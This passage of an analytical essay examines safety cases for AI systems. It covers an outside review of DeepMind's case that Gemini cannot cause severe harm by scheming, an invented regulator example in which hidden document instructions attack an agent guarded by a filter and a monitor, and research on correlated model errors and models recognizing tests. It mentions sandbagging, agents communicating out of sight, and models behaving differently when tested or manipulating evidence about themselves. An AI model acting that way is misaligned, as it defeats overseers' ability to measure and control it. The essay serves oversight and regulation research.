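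An abrupt failure would be harder to forecast. Suppose one query in a million contains a trigger that always makes the model misbehave, and all other queries are harmless. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the trigger. The ten highest scores would almost certainly come from harmless queries, so the line would predict very little risk, yet a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures. The method can forecast a danger that grows gradually, but not one that is absent from the test, such as misbehaviour that begins only when a model recognizes that it is in real use.

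### An outside review of DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least a basic understanding of its own situation. If so, showing that the model lacks either ability is enough to support the claim. They tested Gemini for both abilities and concluded that it had neither.

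Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week for three months on a review, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that requires reviewers to look for "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might be wrong. Each member first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. The team then traced how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence for each claim and wrote three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

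Some basic terms in the safety case were unclear. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. It was unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which could give it new abilities. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment", but that could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls products such as Search and Android.

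The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind used to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Two software failures caused heavy losses without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software.

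The CrowdStrike incident is a good counterexample because, although it was an accident, a scheming model could make a similar change and let it pass for a mistake. Knight Capital is weaker support, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Still, one good counterexample is enough to refute the premise that severe harm cannot happen. DeepMind could repair the argument by describing the oversight of its most sensitive systems and showing that this oversight would stop such a change.

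The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does not reliably show the dangerous abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacks them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was sandbagging, and several of the stealth tests measured similar things, so the model's poor results on them were less reassuring than poor results on more varied tests would have been. The reviewers considered quantifying the strength of the evidence but decided that the numbers would be too subjective.

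Barrett and colleagues concluded that the safety case for Gemini had important gaps for a decision with such high stakes, so it supported a narrower claim than the one DeepMind made. They did not conclude that Gemini was dangerous. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, in which case they judged it by a standard it was not meant to meet. They also praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and publishing its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

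They also wrote that nobody can accept the remaining risks while a case has unresolved defeaters. Assurance 2.0 aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Sweden's nuclear regulator accepted the copper canisters while critics still objected, partly because it had calculated the harm that would result if the critics were right. DeepMind's safety case has no equivalent calculation, and one would be hard to produce because the harm from a capable scheming model has no obvious upper limit.

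### Criticism from safety engineers

Some specialists think AI developers' safety cases are safety cases in name only. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that they usually begin after a model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. According to the paper, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A proper safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired.

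Feakins and his colleagues also found more specific mistakes. One proposed AI safety case supported a claim directly with test results, without explaining why the results justified it. Another paper recommended that developers write "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although British defence authorities had already considered replacing safety cases with risk cases and rejected the idea. Feakins and his colleagues argue that the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust AI safety cases if AI researchers do not use the methods that worked in those industries.

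The drum at WIPP burst after a change of absorbent that nobody had properly evaluated, which supports their main criticism. Developers change AI models far more often than laboratories change how they pack waste. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this criticism by requiring a new risk report every three to six months and an account of any safeguards that changed. But a report on finished models has less influence on how they are built than a safety case that starts before training.

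Other critics doubt that the methods could transfer even if developers used them correctly. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a target like aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour makes no sense for AI alignment, which lacks well-defined types of failure, systems that stay the same, and records of how often failures happen. No finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do.

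*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers specify what an aircraft part should do before they build it, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. An organization that builds a product on another company's model may not know when the model changes. Because there is no accepted standard of correct behaviour, developers often argue only that a system is no worse than an existing one. This is weak evidence of safety if nobody has shown that the existing system was safe.

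The lack of a failure record is the weakest of these objections. Analysts had no record of failed nuclear waste repositories either, so they built their estimates from things they could study, such as old volcanoes and the corrosion of copper. DOE also could not prove that its list of possible failures was complete.

The difference in stability matters more, because copper will corrode by the same chemistry next year as in this year's experiment, but a test of one AI model may provide little evidence about its successor. An AI model, unlike copper, might also detect a test and behave differently. Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, so assessors will have to consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence about itself.

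### The case for keeping the structure

These critics still want developers to use structured arguments, and Feakins and his colleagues want them to use the full method. Navaie compares the situation to medicine, where no trial can include every kind of patient, but rules about evidence still make claims about a drug more reliable and easier to challenge. Lee and her colleagues think stating claims, evidence and a basis for comparison helps people discuss harms that have not happened yet.

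The DeepMind review is good evidence for this defence. The reviewers could attack the premise about human oversight because DeepMind had written it down. If DeepMind had published only Gemini's test scores and a statement that the model was safe, nobody outside the company could have known that the conclusion depended on that premise. Similarly, a reader of Anthropic's report can see how much depends on the claim about covert capabilities and ask for better evidence for it first.

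Even when outsiders can check a claim, someone has to do the checking. In a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Barrett's team spent four person-months on its review, while Finland's nuclear regulator and its outside experts spent more than 250 person-years on one waste repository project.

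A structured argument can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and his colleagues discuss, worries that safety cases make developers reason worse, and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers similarly complain about "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. The risk of this depends largely on whether people who find a weak premise can delay a release until the developer answers them.

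## Making and judging such a claim about an AI system

Suppose a developer asks a regulator to approve an AI agent that runs computer systems for hospitals, banks and power companies, and the regulator can block its release. Customers will use the agent a billion times a year. The developer can build its case by following the same steps as the developer of a waste repository. The agent and its figures are invented, but the evidence about how AI systems fail is real.

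### Setting the limit

The regulator first decides which harm to prevent and how often it would tolerate that harm. Suppose it defines a catastrophe, as California's law does, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion, and it tolerates a 1% chance of one each year. At a billion uses a year, that limit allows one catastrophe per 100 billion uses.

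Nothing in engineering makes 1% the right figure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, associate fatal accidents in aircraft and cars with a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹, and suggest that existential risks from AI might call for 10⁻¹². They call these figures speculative because the right value depends on how many systems are in service, how much people use them and what harm they can do. If 10⁻¹² is the rate per use, a billion uses a year would still carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in that year. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they describe the choice of a tolerable risk as social and political, which is a good reason not to leave it to developers.

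The limit also has to cover the right thing, which in this example is one developer's agent for a year, whichever version is running. If the limit applied separately to each version, a developer that released four versions a year could use the full limit four times. Even with one limit per developer, if ten developers each have an agent that just meets it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10% a year.

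A million representative tests without a catastrophe would not show that the agent meets the limit. By the rule of three, the failure probability could still be 3 in a million, which is 300,000 times the limit and would mean about 3,000 catastrophes a year.

### Listing the dangers

The developer next lists everything that could lead to a catastrophe. In HAZOP, a long-established method, engineers take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest extra prompts for AI, such as "is a lie".

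The list deserves at least as much effort as the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern airliner has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. The software-related crashes they know of came from faulty requirements, as when Boeing did not deal with the failure of a single sensor on the 737 MAX. They also worry that AI developers define the system too narrowly. For this agent, the list should cover the staff who supervise it and how the developer distributes updates, as well as the model.

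Suppose the developer may leave out any danger with a chance below 1 in 10,000 a year, and leaves out 40. These could add up to 0.4% a year, so the dangers in the calculation can total no more than 0.6% if the overall risk is to stay within the 1% limit. The regulator should ask why the developer left out each danger and subtract their combined chance from the limit.

Publishing the list lets outsiders challenge it, as they did at Yucca Mountain. But a detailed list of ways to misuse an AI agent could help an attacker, a risk that a list of volcanic hazards doesn't carry. The developer may therefore have to publish the general categories and show the details only to reviewers.

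### Multiplying three safeguards

Suppose one danger dominates the calculation. An attacker hides instructions in a document, and the agent would cause a catastrophe by following them if nothing stopped it. The developer estimates that such an attack will occur in one use in a million, or 1,000 times a year. It has trained the model to ignore such instructions, a filter checks the documents, and a monitor watches the agent's actions and can halt the agent. Each of these safeguards fails to stop one attack in 1,000.

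Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in a billion. With 1,000 attacks a year, the chance of a catastrophe is then one in a million a year, far below 0.6%. By the rule of three, 3,000 test attacks without a miss support each safeguard's failure rate, so 9,000 attacks are enough for all three, while confirming one in a billion directly would take 3 billion.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the filter and the monitor run on the same model as the agent, and one in 20 of each safeguard's misses comes from a trick that this model cannot detect. All three then fail together on one attack in 20,000, and the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 5% a year, which is 50,000 times the first result and eight times the limit. Adding another monitor that cannot detect the trick would not help.

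To stay within 0.6%, the three safeguards must fail together on no more than six attacks in a million. The developer can test this by attacking all three at once, and 500,000 attacks without a joint failure would support that figure, as long as the test attacks resemble the real ones. Running that many attacks is feasible for software. The developer then does not have to validate that the safeguards are independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that there is no feasible way to do so.

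### How alike AI systems' mistakes are

Safeguards may well share blind spots even when they run on different companies' models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it could weaken AI oversight of other AI just as people come to rely more on that oversight.

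Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

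In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment on separately written software, using AI programmers. They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

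Redundancy still improved reliability about threefold. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, a vote of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million, an improvement of several hundredfold.

None of these experiments measured how often a filter and a monitor miss the same attack, so the one-in-20 figure in the example cannot come from them. They do show that a developer should not assume independence without evidence. Systems can also stop being separate while they run. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents communicated with one another during a test.

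A different kind of safeguard can help more than another AI monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding AI with conventional software simple enough for engineers to understand fully, such as a navigation system that overrides an AI pilot when an unmanned aircraft leaves its permitted airspace. An ordinary program could similarly block certain commands from the agent until a person confirms them. If it catches nine in ten of the attacks that get past the other three safeguards, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 5% to 0.5% a year, which is within the limit. The program helps because it misses different attacks from the AI safeguards, even though it misses a hundred times as many as each of them.

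Such a program works only for dangers that a simple rule can describe. It can recognize a command to shut down a power station, but not a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of code.

### Combining different opinions

The one-in-20 figure needs a source. Suppose the regulator asks four experts what share of the misses have a shared cause, and they answer 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 20%. With the three original safeguards, these answers imply yearly chances of catastrophe of about 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 18%.

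The agent passes on the median, 0.4%, but fails on the mean, which is nearly 5%. The mean is the better measure of risk here for the same reason as at Yucca Mountain, but it depends almost entirely on the fourth expert's estimate. The regulator should find out why that expert disagrees before accepting or dismissing the result. If the expert knows of a trick that defeats all three safeguards, the developer can try it the same day, whereas no one could have settled the volcano experts' disagreement so quickly.

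### Checks that are easier with AI

A developer can run the same agent in the same situation 10,000 times, then change one detail and run it again. Researchers can also look inside the model and record what it does in every use. A geologist, by contrast, has only one mountain to study, can drill only a few holes in it, and cannot rerun the last ice age.

Records of near misses can expose a wrong assumption early. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking violations of lesser claims, such as a self-driving car coming within a metre of a pedestrian. For the agent, the developer can count attacks that get past two of the three original safeguards. If the safeguards fail independently, this should happen about three times in a million attacks, or less than once in 300 years of use. A single case in the first year would be strong evidence that the safeguards do not fail independently.

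At a billion uses a year, the agent also produces evidence quickly. A fault that appears once in a million uses will show up about three times a day, whereas underground corrosion experiments take years.

### When the agent recognizes a test

All these advantages depend on the agent behaving in tests as it does in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors.

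Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize tests. The evidence on whether models then act differently is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. But Anthropic found signs that recognizing a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

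This is a fair objection. A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it can tell that a simulation has no real consequences. A regulator who knows only that the model recognized the test cannot tell in which direction to correct the result.

Some evaluators have judged such results unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason.

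If the agent in the example recognizes 90% of its million clean tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 100,000 are informative, and the upper bound rises from 3,000 catastrophes a year to 30,000. If it recognizes every test, a clean record gives no bound.

A model may act differently when it recognizes a test. Developers can reduce this problem by drawing tests from real use, and looking inside the model may also help. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. A regulator could ask for test results with and without such an adjustment, although the method may not work on models that researchers did not train to have the problem.

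Training can also make the tests misleading even if the agent never recognizes them as tests. Suppose the agent fails one test in 1,000, and the developer trains it on the failures until it fails only one in a million. If 1% of real uses are of a kind the training did not affect, the agent still fails one in 1,000 of those. Its overall failure rate is then about 11 in a million, or 11 times the rate in the tests.

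Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, think this weakness is widespread. They examined seven methods of making AI systems safe and judged that six could fail if a system carried its training over to new situations in a dangerous way. They cite a 2025 experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in many unrelated areas. Their comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory, so it does not show how often the methods would fail together. But it suggests that a developer who combines several of the usual training methods has fewer independent safeguards than it appears to have.

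### Releasing the agent in stages

As with the Finnish repository, the regulator can approve a small step first. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to do this when engineers already have good reason to believe that a system has no serious faults. If the engineers are 95% confident of that, *n* hours without a failure make it likely that the system will run another 10*n* hours without one. In the example, a million tests without a failure would justify 10 million uses. If none of those fail, the regulator could allow 100 million, then a billion.

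Small steps also limit the damage from a wrong estimate. If the true chance of a catastrophe at full use is 20% a year, the first 10 million uses carry only about a 0.2% chance. This advantage disappears if the worst danger does not depend on the number of uses, for example because a single copy of the agent could do irreversible harm.

AI developers cannot yet justify using the tenfold multiplier. It depends on confidence gained from examining a system's design, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand AI systems well enough to gain it. Without that confidence, if a system passes a million tests with no failures, there is only a 50% chance that it will pass the next million with none.

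The other obstacle is that developers keep replacing their models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a new model on 9 June, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the third version on 9 November. At that pace, each version of the agent would serve about 200 million uses before being replaced. If none of those uses ended in catastrophe, the rule of three would still allow up to 15 catastrophes a year at full use.

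The developer therefore has to argue that evidence about one version applies to the next. It can rerun the old tests on the new version and compare the results, but similar results do not show that the two versions behave alike outside those tests. A regulator could reasonably reduce permitted use after each major change and raise it again as the new version builds up a record.

Withdrawing an AI system is much easier than digging up a canister. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's new models went offline on 12 June, three days after release, because of a US government directive on export controls. At a billion uses a year, the example agent would have been used about 8 million times in three days. But a developer cannot take back a stolen copy or undo harm that has already happened.

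### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

With the fourth safeguard, the calculated chance of a catastrophe was 0.5% a year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument behind this figure is wrong, and that the true chance would then be 20% a year. By Ord's formula, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.5%, and the agent fails again. About four-fifths of that comes from the possibility of a mistake, so more work on the calculated 0.5% would hardly change the result.

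The developer can find a better remedy with a what-if analysis, by assuming that every safeguard has failed and asking what the agent could then do. An agent that controls a whole electricity grid could black out a country, but if each copy controls one substation, most failures would affect only a few thousand homes. If restricting the agent's access in this way means that only one failure in five could cause a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe falls to 0.5%, and the agent passes.

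| Assumption | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Within 0.6%? |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards fail independently | 0.0001% | Yes |
| One miss in 20 has a shared cause | 5% | No |
| A fourth safeguard catches nine in ten of the remaining attacks | 0.5% | Yes |
| The argument also has a 10% chance of being wrong | 2.5% | No |
| The developer also restricts the agent's access | 0.5% | Yes |

Restricting access helps whether or not the developer is right about the safeguards. It also makes the agent less useful, so commercial pressure will tend to loosen the restriction. The regulator should make the restriction a condition of approval.

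### What carries over from rock to software

Unlike corroding copper, an AI agent may behave differently when it is being measured. And unlike a volcano that threatens a repository, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a filter, so a failure rate measured against last year's attacks may be out of date even if the agent has not changed.

Geologists and chemists can also use laws that hold in every clay they have studied to calculate how fast sulphide moves through clay. They still argue about what happens to the copper, but these laws limit the possible answers. No comparable theory predicts which requests an AI model will mishandle. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a central weakness of AI evaluation, because without such a theory it is hard to extend test results to untested situations.

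A regulator could ask for a written limit, an open list of exclusions and a what-if analysis now, because none of them requires such a theory. The what-if analysis is harder for a general-purpose model than for this agent, because users can connect the model to almost anything. The developer may be able to limit the harm only by limiting those connections.

Outside review also applies to AI systems, but it has to be faster. The review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, which is longer than Anthropic's recent interval between versions. Reviewers could examine the parts of the argument that rarely change, such as the list of dangers and the limits on access, and check the test results for each new version separately. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. A regulator could pay a second team to write one while the developer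 prepares its own case.

Some conditions in the carbon storage rules would also be useful in a permit for an AI agent. The permit could require the developer to report serious incidents within 24 hours and to pause the agent whenever its monitor stops working. The pause matters because broken instruments helped to hide the leak at Decatur.

Liability is less adequate. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss has an average cost of $10 million a year, so a financial guarantee based on the average, like ADM's, would cover only a hundredth of the loss if it happened. Making the developer pay still gives it a reason to prevent accidents whose damage it could pay for, but no payment can make up for thousands of deaths.

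### Should developers state a probability?

The example produced yearly chances of failure from 0.0001% to 18% for the same three safeguards, depending on an assumption that nobody had tested. Critics can take this range as proof that such figures are worthless. A developer could publish the lowest figure, and an official or journalist might remember it without the assumption it depends on.

Navaie wants the evidence required for AI alignment to become stronger as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse, but he does not want a numerical target. A regulator can apply that rule without knowing whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. Critics of using numbers can also cite the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, who considered putting figures on the strength of the evidence and decided that these would be too subjective.

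The main argument for giving numbers is that verbal estimates rest on the same guesses but leave them unstated. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might reasonably take these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance that such misalignment exists and nothing mitigates the harm. Another might just as reasonably take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance, 15 times as high.

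Ratings in words are also hard to check. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected an editing mistake in the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Anthropic's later change from "very low" to "low" was a real reassessment. Readers cannot tell in either case whether the two ratings differ by a factor of two or a hundred.

Numbers can also help find a system's weak point, even when they are guesses. In the example, they showed that shared failures matter far more than each safeguard's own failure rate, which a verbal rating would not have revealed. The developer therefore had reason to test the safeguards together and restrict the agent's access, although none of the numbers was reliable enough to justify approval by itself.

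On balance, developers should state probabilities, but they should give them as ranges, list their assumptions, and distinguish what they measured from what they judged. Regulators should not approve a system merely because the range lies below a limit. They should also ask for forecasts of less severe events that happen often enough to check. If a developer predicts 10 serious incidents in a year and 40 occur, its estimates for catastrophes deserve less trust too.

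### Questions for a regulator

Bloomfield and Rushby organize their advice around four questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, how the danger it poses should affect its development, and how much to trust it. A regulator can make these questions more specific for a claim about a rare catastrophe.

1. Which version of the model does the claim cover, with which tools, memory and users?
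2. Who chose the limit, and does it cover all versions and copies together?
3. What did the developer leave out of its list of dangers, and how much could the exclusions add up to?
4. Which figures did the developer measure, and which did somebody judge? How accurate were that person's earlier forecasts?
5. How often did the safeguards fail together when testers attacked all of them at once?
6. Could the model tell the tests from real use, and how did that change its behaviour?
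7. Why should evidence about an earlier version apply to this one?
8. How did the list of dangers change the way the developer built the model? Feakins and colleagues suggest, for example, altering the training to limit what a model can do with dangerous weapons.
9. How much harm could follow if the main argument is wrong?
10. What finding would make the developer withdraw the system, how fast could it do so, and who would decide?

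A reviewer can recognize some weak figures before checking any data. If a developer claims a failure probability of one in a billion after 9,000 test attacks, most of the support for that claim must come from something other than the tests, and the developer should be able to say what it is. If the developer multiplied several small probabilities to get the figure, they should have evidence about whether those failures occur together. An estimate of total risk is also suspect if it is far below the chance that the argument contains a mistake, or if it falls just below the limit after the developer revises inputs nobody has measured.

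A failure probability stated without a range is a warning sign, and so is a range that stays the same after a serious incident. The regulator can also ask what test result would have made the developer's estimate ten times higher. If the developer cannot name one, its tests did not support the estimate.
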